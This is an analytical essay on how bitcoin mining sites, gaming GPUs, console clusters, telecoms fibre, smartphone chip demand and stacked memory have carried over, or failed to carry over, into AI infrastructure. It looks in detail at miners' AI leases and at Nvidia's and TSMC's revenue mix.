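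Riot's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 allow a rough comparison between mining and hosting, which is renting out space and power for other companies' computers. Mining brought in $113.7 million, and its electricity cost $73.5 million. If Riot paid four cents per kilowatt-hour, it used about 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours, a constant draw of about 840 megawatts. Its mining revenue was then about $540,000 a year for each megawatt. After subtracting electricity and other direct costs and adding the credits for switching off, it kept about $160,000 a year for each megawatt.

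Riot expects the 191-megawatt lease at Rockdale to earn an average of $365 million to $411 million a year after operating costs, or about $2 million per megawatt. That is about twelve times what mining earns per megawatt. The comparison slightly favors the lease, which counts only power that reaches the tenant's computers. If cooling and losses add another quarter, Riot earns about $1.6 million per megawatt of grid power, or ten times as much as mining.

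The landlord also has to pay for the data centre first. 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026) reports that a TeraWulf subsidiary borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent in October 2025. At that rate, repaying $10 million in equal instalments over 20 years costs about $1 million a year. The landlord would therefore keep roughly half of the $2 million, still about six times what Riot made from mining. If the bitcoin price doubled and competition stayed the same, mining would make about $700,000 per megawatt, still less than hosting.

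Including the cost of its machines, which Riot spreads over three years, each bitcoin it mined in the second quarter cost 126.5 percent of what it was worth. The figure for the third quarter was about 111 percent, according to 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026). Excluding the cost of the machines, a bitcoin cost Riot $39,265 to produce in the third quarter, when the average price was $70,855. It therefore made sense for Riot to keep running the machines it owned, but hardly to replace them. Riot spent $25 million on new machines in the second quarter, down from $71 million a year earlier.

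The depreciation schedule of Riot's mining machines suits its move into hosting quite well. Riot will have depreciated about three-quarters of the machines' remaining book value of $472 million by the end of 2027, when its large data-centre tenants start to arrive.

### Core Scientific

Core Scientific was one of the largest American bitcoin miners when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. The bitcoin price had collapsed, electricity had become more expensive, and a major customer, the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, had stopped paying its bills. The company kept mining throughout the bankruptcy and emerged in January 2024. Three months later, Bitcoin's scheduled halving cut the reward for each block from 6.25 new coins to 3.125.

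In March 2024 CoreWeave, a former Ethereum miner, leased 16 megawatts at Core Scientific's data centre in Austin. In June it signed 12-year contracts for another 200 megawatts, worth $3.5 billion, and offered to buy Core Scientific for about $1 billion, or $5.75 a share. Core Scientific refused the offer but kept signing contracts with CoreWeave, which totalled 590 megawatts and $10.2 billion by February 2025. CoreWeave agreed to pay for much of the conversion work, which was a great help to Core Scientific because it had just been bankrupt.

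CoreWeave made a second bid for Core Scientific, its landlord, in July 2025, worth about $9 billion. It offered 0.1235 of its own shares for each Core Scientific share, valuing Core Scientific at $20.40 a share. The purchase would have freed CoreWeave from about $10 billion of future rent. But the exchange ratio was fixed, so the value of the offer fell with CoreWeave's share price. Two Seas Capital, a large Core Scientific shareholder, campaigned against the deal, and shareholders voted it down on 30 October 2025.

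Core Scientific's shareholders were probably right to reject CoreWeave's offer of 0.1235 of a CoreWeave share for each of theirs, though neither company's shares have done well since. On 6 November 2026, CoreWeave's shares were priced at $46.40 and Core Scientific's at $11.76 (Ehsan, 2026, *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining*). At those prices, the offer would have been worth $5.73 per Core Scientific share, almost exactly what CoreWeave had offered in 2024.

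In the third quarter of 2026, hosting brought in $215.4 million of Core Scientific's $232.9 million in revenue, or about 92 percent, up from 18 percent a year earlier. *채굴은 750만 달러 매출총손실, 임대는 마진 60%…코어사이언티픽이 채굴을 버리는 이유* (채, 2026) reports that mining made a gross loss of $7.5 million, while hosting had a margin of 60 percent. The chief executive, Adam Sullivan, told investors that he expected the company to stop mining by the end of the year. The company was more cautious in its written results, saying only that it would convert the remaining mines as circumstances allowed.

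CoreWeave was paying for 485 of its 590 megawatts by then, more than two years after the first large contracts. Core Scientific was testing about 100 more before handing them over. Earlier, in November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year by about $150 million because a data-centre developer was behind schedule. Press reports identified the site as Core Scientific's in Denton, Texas, where bad weather had delayed construction.

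Core Scientific's only paying tenant was CoreWeave, whose share price had almost halved in a month. CoreWeave had 3.7 gigawatts under contract, so it could replace Core Scientific much more easily than Core Scientific could replace it. Core Scientific will depend less on CoreWeave if AMD's leases for 530 megawatts begin in 2027 as planned.

### The other tenants and their guarantors

On 3 November 2025 IREN announced a contract with Microsoft, and Cipher, another Bitcoin miner, announced one with Amazon. Some analysts had thought that year, with good reason, that the largest cloud companies would avoid former mines. Many mines were far from cities and major fibre routes, and most of their owners had poor credit and had never run a data centre. CoreWeave was in a hurry and could not be as selective.

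| Site | Customer | Megawatts | Years | Contract value | Average per megawatt per year | Who stands behind the payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core Scientific, several states | CoreWeave | 590 | 12 | $10.2 billion | $1.4 million | CoreWeave |
| IREN, Childress, Texas | Microsoft | 200 | 5 | $9.7 billion | $9.7 million, including chips | Microsoft |
| Cipher, Black Pearl, Texas | Amazon | 300 | 15 | $5.5 billion | $1.2 million | Amazon |
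| Cipher, Barber Lake, Texas | Fluidstack | 207 | 20 | $9.1 billion | $2.2 million | Google, in part |
| TeraWulf, Hawesville, Kentucky | Anthropic | 401 | 20 | $19 billion | $2.4 million | Google |
| Riot, Rockdale, Texas | Unnamed AI company | 191 | 20 | $9.1 billion | $2.4 million | Guarantee unfinished in August 2026 |
| Riot, Corsicana, Texas | The same company | 910 | 15 | $28 billion | $2.1 million | Unclear |

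Rents have risen since 2024, but by less than it appears from the table. A rent that rises 3 percent a year averages about a third more over 20 years than in its first year, so a lease averaging $2.4 million per megawatt would start at about $1.8 million. Amazon's rent looks low partly because the 300 megawatts probably include power for cooling.

Unlike the others, Microsoft's contract is for computing power, so IREN has to buy the chips. Microsoft agreed to pay a fifth of the price in advance, which helps, but it can leave after five years. If it does, IREN will have to find someone else to rent a large number of ageing GPUs. A landlord that supplies only the building avoids this risk but earns much less per megawatt.

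Google has mostly guaranteed other companies' rent instead of renting the sites itself. In September 2025, Cipher's Barber Lake site was leased by Fluidstack, a young cloud company that few lenders would trust with billions of dollars. Google promised to cover part of the rent if Fluidstack could not pay. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, reports that Google's guarantees for data centres it doesn't own grew from $6.5 billion to as much as $44 billion in nine months, and describes them as a way to sell Google's own AI chips in competition with Nvidia. The total includes guarantees for data centres other than former miners' sites.

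The analysts were partly right. Microsoft signed for only five years, and Google did not lease the buildings itself, although its guarantees put a lot of its money at risk. Amazon signed a long lease directly with a miner, which is the clearest evidence against the analysts.

Riot's Corsicana lease, announced on 4 November 2026, is by far the largest in the table. The tenant rents 332 acres of land with power and must pay for all 910 megawatts whether it uses them or not. It also bears nearly all the operating costs, so Riot expects to keep about 99 percent of the rent. Riot plans to deliver 400 megawatts in September 2027, 200 in January 2028 and the last 310 in July 2028. Rent on each part starts no more than 60 days after delivery.

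Riot estimates that construction will cost $6 million per megawatt, or about $5.5 billion in total. It will put in $2 million per megawatt, roughly one year's rent, and the other $4 million is supposed to come from loans that the tenant repays in stages. If lenders refuse, the tenant must provide the money and can deduct it from the rent. Riot's work at Corsicana seems to be less extensive than at Rockdale, yet the rent per megawatt is almost as high, so the tenant appears to be paying mainly to get a large amount of power early.

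### Signed contracts and working sites

In July 2026, Sandmark's *Bitcoin Miners' AI Deals Top $100bn, Filling Void Left by Mining Revenue* (2026) counted more than $114 billion in contracts that miners had announced since June 2024, including about $32 billion for TeraWulf and $16.8 billion for Hut 8. Riot's two large leases later added $37 billion. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Cipher has also extended its Barber Lake lease to 20 years, which adds about $5 billion. These deals brought the total to over $150 billion by November.

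These sums are spread over three to 25 years. If the average contract lasts 15 years, $150 billion comes to about $10 billion a year. For comparison, Sandmark cites an estimate by asset manager VanEck that Bitcoin miners worldwide took in $1.12 billion in May 2026, or a little over $13 billion a year at that rate.

Sandmark's total covers AI contracts signed by companies with a background in mining, and not all of the money is for former bitcoin mining sites. TeraWulf's campus for Anthropic is on the site of a closed aluminium smelter that the company bought in 2026, and Hut 8's first big AI project, in Louisiana, is on new land. The total also includes Applied Digital, which mainly provided space for other companies' mining machines, and a contract under which HIVE rents out GPUs.

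Most of the leased capacity did not exist yet. By early November 2026, Core Scientific and Riot had together signed leases for about 2,270 megawatts but were collecting rent on only about 510, nearly all of it Core Scientific's. Riot had handed over only the first 25 megawatts leased to AMD, and its base rent for the third quarter was $7.7 million, about 4 percent of its revenue. Cipher collected its first rent that quarter, at Black Pearl. Hut 8 was still working to deliver its contracted projects (Hut 8, 2026).

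Stock analysts had expected the companies to move into AI at very different speeds. In February, Ansari (2026) collected their forecasts for the share of each company's 2026 revenue that would come from AI and similar computing work. The average forecast was 71 percent for Core Scientific and IREN, 70 percent for TeraWulf, 34 percent for Cipher, 15 percent for HIVE and 13 percent for Riot. Core Scientific had passed the analysts' forecast by the second quarter, when hosting made up 83 percent of its revenue. Riot's share was about 10 percent in the third quarter, and more than half of that was the tenant's repayment of fitting-out costs.

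### Paying for construction

Until AI companies start paying rent, the owners have to find the money elsewhere. Riot has sold most of its bitcoin, raising about $1.5 billion from 20,264 coins in the first nine months of 2026. *Riot Platforms Sold 79% of Its Bitcoin Last Quarter* (Daodu, 2026) reports that its holdings fell from 11,380 coins to 2,418 in the third quarter alone. Bitcoin mining has therefore supplied some of the money for AI data centres as well as the sites. Riot cannot raise as much this way again, because its remaining coins were worth only about $200 million.

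Other companies have relied more on debt. Core Scientific had about $4.3 billion of long-term debt in November 2026, more than its stock market value of $3.8 billion. TeraWulf owes $248 million a year in interest on its $3.2 billion of bonds, while its second-quarter revenue was $44.8 million, or about $180 million a year. It can afford the interest only if it finishes its buildings and the tenants pay. If a building is six months late, the owner loses six months' rent but still has to pay the interest.

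TeraWulf raised about $1 billion in April 2026 by selling new shares at $19 each. On 4 November its shares fell 6.6 percent, to $11.70, even though it announced Google's support for the Anthropic project that day. *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Cipher's shares fell 18 percent and IREN's 9 percent the same day, and attributes investors' unease to the question of who pays before the tenants move in. Riot's shares rose about 14 percent in early trading that day, possibly in part because its new tenant had agreed to cover most of the construction cost.

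### What happened to mining

Core Scientific's mining revenue fell from $57.4 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $12.3 million a year later. The average bitcoin price dropped 38 percent, which alone would have reduced revenue to about $36 million, so the company must have mined only about a third as many coins. Riot mined 16 percent more coins, but its mining revenue still fell 28 percent, to $116 million.

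VanEck's figure for all miners' revenue in May 2026 was 26 percent lower than a year before. Total revenue depends mainly on the price of bitcoin, because the network creates about 450 new coins a day however many machines are running. When a mine closes, the remaining miners collect the coins it would have earned, so sites switching to AI do not explain the fall.

The combined speed of all Bitcoin mining machines would be a better sign of sites leaving mining. It was higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Riot. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so some sites could close without the total falling. Several large American companies were leaving or preparing to leave, but other miners had more than made up for the computing power they removed.

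## What carried over to AI and what did not

An AI company that takes over a Bitcoin mine keeps the grid connection and gets rid of the mining machines. The other adjacent industries also left AI some things it could use and some it could not, but the proportions varied widely.

| | Gaming GPUs | Web text and images | Ethereum mining | Bitcoin mining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the industry built | Programmable chips, sold by the million | Pages, posts and captioned photographs | Warehouses of gaming cards | Sites with cheap power, full of ASICs |
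| For whom | Mostly game players | Website visitors, mostly at advertisers' expense | People mining ether | People mining bitcoin |
| State of AI at the time | Funded, but neural networks out of favour | The same until 2012, then growing fast | Growing fast | Growing fast |
| AI's share of the market then | Almost none | Almost none | Small for gaming cards, large for data-centre chips | Almost none before 2024 |
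| What carried over | The chips, their software and each new generation | Copies of the text and images | Operating skill, and perhaps a few million cards fit for small jobs | Land, grid connections and substations |
| What AI developers had to add | Training software, later more memory and faster links | Labels, filters and specialised recordings | Nearly everything needed for large models | Buildings, cooling, backup power, fibre and every chip |
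| How long it lasts | A few years per card | As long as somebody keeps a copy | A few years per card | Decades for the connection, about three years for the machines |

Only the GPU and the early web grew while AI researchers were neglecting the method that would later use them. Ethereum mining began in 2015, and most large Bitcoin sites are newer, so mining came too late to be an example of capacity building up while AI was stalled. It does show that owners will switch capacity to AI when AI pays better, as it does for Riot. In an investment slump, nobody would have offered Riot those leases, and it would probably have kept mining.

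### Conditions for reuse

An asset can carry over to AI only if it is useful for something besides its original job. A one-megawatt Bitcoin mine holds about 286 mining machines (ASICs) at 3.5 kilowatts each. An AI tenant has no use for these machines, which cost very roughly a million dollars new, at least as much as the sheds and their electrical equipment.

Converting an asset also has to be cheaper or quicker than buying a new one. Ethereum miners' cards mostly failed this test because they needed new servers, while Bitcoin sites pass it mainly because converting them saves time.

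How long an asset keeps its value depends on how fast its replacements improve. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, a card that cost $1,000 has to compete after five years with a new one that does the same work for about $220. Grid connections and photographs used as data don't lose value this way.

Owners can also refuse access, as Nvidia did with its GeForce licence and closed platforms do with logins.

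General usefulness, cheap conversion, durability and legal access fit these four industries well. That is partly because these factors were derived from those industries, so games consoles and telecoms cables are a fairer test.

### PlayStation 3 clusters

Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006 with a processor called Cell, in which one conventional core directs eight small ones that do most of the arithmetic. According to DCD's *The PlayStation supercomputer*, Sony and its partner IBM hoped from the start that the design would spread to data centres. The console could run Linux, a free operating system. Sony at first sold the console for less than it cost to make, expecting to recover the loss on games.

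The US Air Force Research Laboratory joined 1,716 PlayStation 3 consoles into a supercomputer called Condor. *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010) reports that Condor cost $2 million, while the cheapest comparable machines cost $50 million to $80 million. One of its jobs was to run an early AI program that read 20 pages of text a second. The program could recover sentences with about 99.9 percent accuracy when 20 to 30 percent of the characters were missing.

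The price comparison makes the consoles look better than they were. They supplied 270 of Condor's theoretical 500 trillion calculations a second, according to *Energy Efficiency Evaluation and Benchmarking of AFRL's Condor High Performance Computer* (Luley, Usmail and Barnell, 2011). The rest came from 78 servers with two Nvidia cards each. A console had only 256 megabytes of memory, of which Linux could use about 200. In a standard test that solves large sets of equations, the laboratory ran the consoles on a table with 5,440 rows and columns and the Nvidia servers on one with 51,080, which holds 88 times as many numbers. Condor did well on radar images and damaged text because the laboratory had picked hardware to suit those jobs.

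Software was also harder to convert for the consoles than for Nvidia's cards. To run the test on Nvidia's cards, programmers changed how it reserved memory and redirected some of its calculations to a ready-made Nvidia library. For Cell, they had to rewrite the most demanding routines by hand, and each small core could work directly on only 256 kilobytes of code and data. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* reports that the economists Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth later put the cost of adapting software to a specialised chip at $11 per line. At that price, converting a million-line program would have cost more than five times as much as building Condor.

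Sony then withdrew access. The slimmer consoles it introduced in September 2009 could not run Linux, and in *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) Sony announced that it would remove the feature from older consoles too, citing security. The Air Force's consoles were not online and did not need the update, but Techdirt's *Air Force PS3 Supercomputer Screwed By Sony Killing Off Linux Support* (2010) quotes the laboratory complaining that consoles repaired by Sony came back with the new software.

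The chip's line ended soon afterwards. In 2008 a supercomputer called Roadrunner, with 12,000 improved Cell chips, became the first to exceed a quadrillion calculations a second on the standard test, according to TOP500's *With Roadrunner's Retirement, Petascale Enters Middle Age*. IBM had planned a successor to the chip with 32 small cores, but *A Different Kind of Cell Division at IBM* reports that an IBM vice-president told a German news site there would be none. For the PlayStation 4, Sony chose an AMD processor and AMD graphics, which Prickett Morgan (2013) compared to notebook computer parts in *Sony Ditches Power For PlayStation 4, And This Matters To IBM i*.

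The failure of Cell, the PlayStation 3's processor, suggests that a chip design's durability should be judged by whether compatible successors keep coming. Sony sold more than 80 million PlayStation 3s, but even that large a consumer market did not keep the design alive. Console players needed a new chip only about once every seven years, and they did not care whether it could run the Air Force's software. A GeForce card also becomes outdated in a few years, but its owner can buy a better one that runs the same CUDA programs.

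### Fibre from the telecoms boom

An optical fibre carries data as pulses of light, and a long-distance cable contains many fibres, usually inside a buried plastic pipe called a conduit. In the late 1990s American telecoms companies laid far more fibre than they could use. According to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's talk *What caused the telecom crash*, the length of fibre in long-distance networks grew fivefold in the four years to the end of 2001. Over the same period, new equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data by sending many colours of light down it at once. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

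Many companies had believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. It was doubling about once a year, and at the end of 1997 the internet used only a tenth of long-distance capacity. Private data lines used 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent a year, and telephone calls used the other 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent. Four years of growth at those rates gives

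0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

which matches Odlyzko's total.

Even then, people disagreed about how much of the fibre was idle. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* put the share in use at 5 percent in 2001. Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* reports both an estimate by the bank Merrill Lynch that less than 3 percent of American capacity was in use and a study by the consultancy TeleChoice that found demand was at least 70 percent of supply on 14 of 22 routes. Executives complained that some analysts were mixing lit fibre, which has equipment at both ends, with dark fibre, which does not. This mixing probably explains most of the gap, since a carrier can be short of lit fibre while owning a lot of dark fibre.

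In *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, Hogendorn (2004) counts 19 national networks by 2001 and reports that almost all of their owners were in bankruptcy in 2002. But he disputes that the companies physically built too many routes. More than half of the expansion came from companies swapping or leasing space on one another's routes, and by the mileage they owned outright, the industry was equivalent to about eight equal-sized firms. His findings are compatible with Odlyzko's figures, because Hogendorn counts a trench once however many fibres lie in it.

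He also distinguishes the parts of a bankrupt network that can be moved from those that cannot. Lasers and switches can go to another route or another buyer. A trench between two cities has no other use, so whoever buys it keeps it in operation, with less debt to repay. Some of the routes had been used for something else first. Qwest began as part of a railway company and Williams owned gas pipelines, and both had land along which they could lay cable.

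Buyers did turn up for the boom's unused fibre. Google said in 2006 that it had been buying dark fibre in bulk to connect its data centres, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google* (2006). Yet much of the boom's fibre was still dark around 2013, and Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* found that nobody had a clear idea how much. By then companies were laying new cable again. They installed 19 million miles of fibre in the United States in 2011, the most since 2000.

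Andrew Odlyzko had the impression that much of the idle fibre never carried any data, because better fibre came on the market before it was needed. He wrote this in a 2023 message to network engineers, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*. In popular accounts, the fibre was eventually used. The conduits were more useful. Carriers had often buried four and pulled cable through only one, and some later used the empty ones for new fibre. Odlyzko was relying on conversations and asked the engineers for real data.

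Recent projects by Lumen, which now owns several of the boom's networks, give some support for this. In 2024 Lumen ordered a new cable that fits two to four times as much fibre into its existing conduits, mainly to serve AI data centres, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Lumen, Corning Strike Fiber Supply Deal*. Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025) reports that Lumen plans to add 34 million miles of fibre between cities by the end of 2028. One of its predecessors left as many as a dozen conduits on some routes, though Lumen is also leasing conduit on 55 routes where it needs more. Similarly, under Google's billion-dollar agreement with Verizon in July 2026, Verizon will use existing fibre where it can and build new routes elsewhere, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon's $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks*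 (2026).

The conditions work reasonably well for fibre if applied to each part separately. The lasers aged fastest, the strands aged more slowly, and the conduits are still in use after 25 years.

### How a mass market helps everyone, and when it stops

Economists call a technology general purpose if it spreads through many industries, keeps improving, and leads its users to invent things of their own. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) that the users of such a technology unintentionally help one another. When one industry buys more chips, improving chips becomes more profitable, and every other industry gets the improvement too. No buyer takes this benefit to others into account, so in their model the technology improves more slowly than would be best for everyone. Neural-network researchers around 2009 were an extreme case, since they bought almost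 nothing and still got a new generation of GPUs every two years.

The arrangement depends on many users wanting the same chip. Thompson and Spanuth (2019) argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that this shared demand is ending for ordinary processors. A custom chip costs tens of millions of dollars to develop, and for decades it was usually not worth it because general-purpose chips soon caught up. From 2000 to 2004, processor performance per dollar rose 48 percent a year, so a custom chip with a tenfold lead would have lost it in about six years. From 2008 to 2013, it rose 8 percent a year, and the same lead would have lasted about thirty years.

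In Thompson and Spanuth's model, a customer who needed about 83,000 chips in the earlier period could justify a custom design only if it was 100 times faster than a general-purpose chip. In the later period, it needed to be only twice as fast. As large customers switch to custom chips, less money remains for improving the general-purpose chip. It then improves more slowly, so more customers switch. Thompson and Spanuth expect a "fast lane" for uses such as AI and a "slow lane" for everyone else, including climate modelling, which is too small a market for its own chip.

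AI chips now use some of the most advanced manufacturing processes, and AI companies pay heavily for them. Thompson and Spanuth wrongly expected specialised chips to use older processes, which would weaken demand for the newest factories. But they were right that chip designs would diverge. Better circuits for AI do little for databases, and AI gains little from better circuits for drawing triangles. Some benefits now flow from AI to gaming. Nvidia's gaming cards have included AI circuits since 2018, and games use them to sharpen low-resolution images.

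GPUs suited AI partly because AI research changed to suit them. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it fits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Most of the algorithms behind deep neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s. Several groups built special chips for them, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving the chips. Hooker calls the GPU a "hardware fluke". It was a fluke for the researchers who benefited, but less so for Nvidia, which had spent a lot on making its chips programmable.

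Her best recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which are built around large matrix multiplications. Few researchers will persist with a method that takes far longer to test. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. It suggests that hardware built for them may hold back text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once. This is a weaker example, because most text diffusion models are themselves Transformers and run on the same chips.

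Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might have disappointed on any chip. But Steinkraus and colleagues chose neural networks partly because they suited graphics cards, so the selection Hooker describes has happened at least once.

### Selection bias and the next case

People write histories of the GPU because it turned out to matter, but hardly anyone writes about the physics cards that Ageia sold to gamers from 2006, which also did many small calculations at once. Judging an industry's chance of helping AI from the well-known successes therefore makes that chance look higher than it is.

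Suppose that 50 consumer industries each had an independent 4 percent chance of producing something that AI would badly need. The chance that at least one would produce it is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how AI could be likely to get help from some industry even if any particular one was unlikely to provide it. On Hooker's argument, the chance is higher still, because researchers can adopt whichever method suits the available hardware.

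The winner would have been hard to pick in advance, and a careful forecaster could easily have chosen Cell. The PlayStation 3, which used the Cell processor, and Nvidia's GeForce 8800 went on sale within days of each other in November 2006. Nvidia had only just announced CUDA, while Cell had IBM's support and a plan for data centres. Two years later, Cell's successor was in the world's fastest computer.

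Forecasts about chips are difficult because they depend on which algorithms AI will use, and even the GPU could lose its position. *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, points out that deep learning is unusual in letting so many chips work on one problem at once. If a better training method required millions of small steps in strict order, a training run might be able to use only a few dozen or perhaps a hundred of the GPUs in a huge data centre. The essay puts the probability of such a change below 25 percent.

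If models had to be trained in strict order, the change would do much less harm to a grid connection, a conduit or an archive of human writing than to a chip, because the models would still need power, data and a way to reach users. These are therefore safer predictions than a chip for what another industry might supply next. The best sign that an industry could supply a chip is probably a market that already buys a compatible new version every couple of years, and PC gaming is still one of the few consumer markets that does.

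## Who pays for chips now, and who would if AI demand fell

Gamers still buy new Nvidia cards every couple of years, and they spend several times as much on them as they did when Nvidia launched CUDA, but they account for a much smaller share of the company's revenue. In fiscal 2008, GeForce chips alone brought in 61 percent of revenue. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue, or 93 percent, and everything else brought in about $8.2 billion.

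Games account for only part of the $8.2 billion. The figure covers Edge Computing, a category Nvidia introduced in spring 2026 and defines as devices for "agentic and physical AI", including PCs, game consoles, workstations, mobile base stations, robots and cars. Nvidia (2026) said the change better reflected its "current and future growth drivers". Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) compared eight quarters that Nvidia had reported under both the old and new categories, and found that Edge Computing equals the old gaming, professional graphics, automotive and "OEM & Other" lines added together.

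Nvidia last reported gaming revenue separately in its *Form 8-K* (2026), at $3.7 billion for the quarter to 25 January 2026 and $16.0 billion for the whole year, or 7.4 percent of that year's revenue. Edge Computing has grown since then, but Nvidia (2026) attributed the growth in the July quarter to workstations and said that sales for consumer PCs had slowed. Gaming therefore probably brought in $4 billion to $5 billion in the October quarter, around 4 percent of revenue. Some people buy workstations to run AI models, so total Edge Computing revenue overstates Nvidia's revenue from outside AI.

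In fiscal 2008, Nvidia's GeForce revenue was 3.6 times its spending on research and development. In fiscal 2026, its gaming revenue, even before subtracting the cost of making the cards, was less than the $18.5 billion it spent on research and development. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, calls demand for AI infrastructure the "central determinant" of the company's financial performance, which is hard to dispute.

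Nvidia's Graphics segment, which covers GeForce and workstation cards, is still very profitable by ordinary standards. It made an operating profit of $3.9 billion on $7.9 billion of revenue in the July quarter. But it bears only part of the cost of designing its chips, because Nvidia divides the cost of shared engineering between Graphics and the segment that includes data centres, which made $62.7 billion. AI companies now pay for much of the engineering in gamers' cards, whereas around 2008 scientists were using a chip that gamers had mostly paid to develop.

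### How phones paid for new factories

Like Nvidia, Apple designs chips but pays other companies to make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the chips on leading-edge nodes, the newest generations of manufacturing technology, which have the smallest and most efficient transistors. Each node takes years to develop and requires expensive new machines, so TSMC needs a customer to order a huge number of chips soon after the node is ready.

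In the 2010s, phone companies placed those orders, and Apple's were the largest. Apple's first chip from TSMC went into the iPhone 6 in 2014. Jeff Williams, then Apple's chief operating officer, said in 2017 that TSMC had invested $9 billion to make the chip, nearly half its annual revenue at the time. He said 6,000 people had worked around the clock to get the factory ready in 11 months. TSMC's accounts do not name its customers, but the largest, almost certainly Apple, provided between a fifth and a quarter of its revenue in the late 2010s.

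Phone chips also suit new nodes because they are small. A new manufacturing process leaves many defects, and one defect can ruin a chip. If there are D defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, the share of chips of area A that have none is about

e^(−D × A)

A phone chip is about one square centimetre, while a large AI chip is about eight. Early in a node's life, with perhaps 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61 percent of the phone chips would be free of defects but only 2 percent of the AI chips. Once TSMC has reduced defects to 0.1 per square centimetre, those shares rise to 90 and 45 percent. The real gap is smaller, because Nvidia switches off the faulty parts of a chip and still sells it. Phone buyers therefore paid for TSMC to learn how to make each node work, and Nvidia's data-centre chips arrived later.

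| TSMC node | First iPhone | First Nvidia data-centre GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 nanometre | 2015 | 2016 |
| 7 nanometre | 2018 | 2020 |
| 5 nanometre | 2020 | 2022 |
| 3 nanometre | 2023 | 2026 |

TSMC's revenue has shifted from phones to larger chips, although phone companies have not cut their spending.

| | 2019 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC's revenue | $34.6 billion | $122 billion |
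| Share from smartphones | 49% | 29% |
| Share from high-performance computing | 30% | 58% |
| Revenue from smartphones, from the rows above | about $17 billion | about $35 billion |
| Capital spending | $14.9 billion | $40.9 billion |

By the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing had reached 68 percent of TSMC's revenue. Besides AI chips, this category includes PC processors, game-console chips such as the PlayStation 5's main chip, ordinary server processors and network equipment. TSMC said that AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI data centres, made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, which is less than a third of the high-performance total.

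That figure is too low for AI as a whole because it leaves out the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers. If these added several percentage points, AI accounted for about a quarter of TSMC's revenue in 2025. The category's share has since risen by ten points, probably almost entirely because of AI. A reasonable guess for the third quarter of 2026 is 35 to 45 percent. AI is now probably TSMC's largest source of revenue, but TSMC depends on it far less than Nvidia does.

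### Memory

High-bandwidth memory reached the market in June 2015 on a gaming card, AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, which had four gigabytes of it, made by the Korean company SK Hynix. Manufacturers make this memory by stacking thin memory chips and running tiny wires vertically through the stack. They then place the stack beside the processor, where there is room for thousands of short connections. The Fury X could read 512 gigabytes a second, compared with 320 for AMD's previous top card.

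AI companies now buy nearly all stacked memory. They value it because a chip running a language model has to read a large part of the model from memory for each new word. Nvidia put stacked memory in a data-centre GPU in 2016. Demand from gamers did not last, because the memory was expensive and games ran well enough on cheaper kinds, and AMD released its last gaming card with it in 2019.

One of Nvidia's newest AI racks holds 72 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory each, about 20,700 gigabytes in total. Making this memory takes roughly three times as much factory space per gigabyte as making ordinary memory. A rack therefore uses about as much memory-making capacity as 5,000 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

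Three companies make most of the world's memory, and they have moved capacity to AI. One of them, Micron, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. In February 2026 the research firm IDC forecast that phone shipments would fall about 13 percent that year because of memory costs. The same month, the PC game seller Valve said shortages were forcing it to reconsider the price and launch date of its living-room gaming computer, the Steam Machine.

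AI companies pay more for memory too. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further the next year. She attributed the memory shortage largely to "the AI buildout itself". Nvidia can raise its own prices to cover most of the increase. A company selling $200 phones has much less room to raise prices, and the slowdown in consumer PC sales suggests that gamers are also buying less. AI demand is therefore reducing some of the consumer spending that would have to replace it in a slump.

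### How exposed the chip companies are

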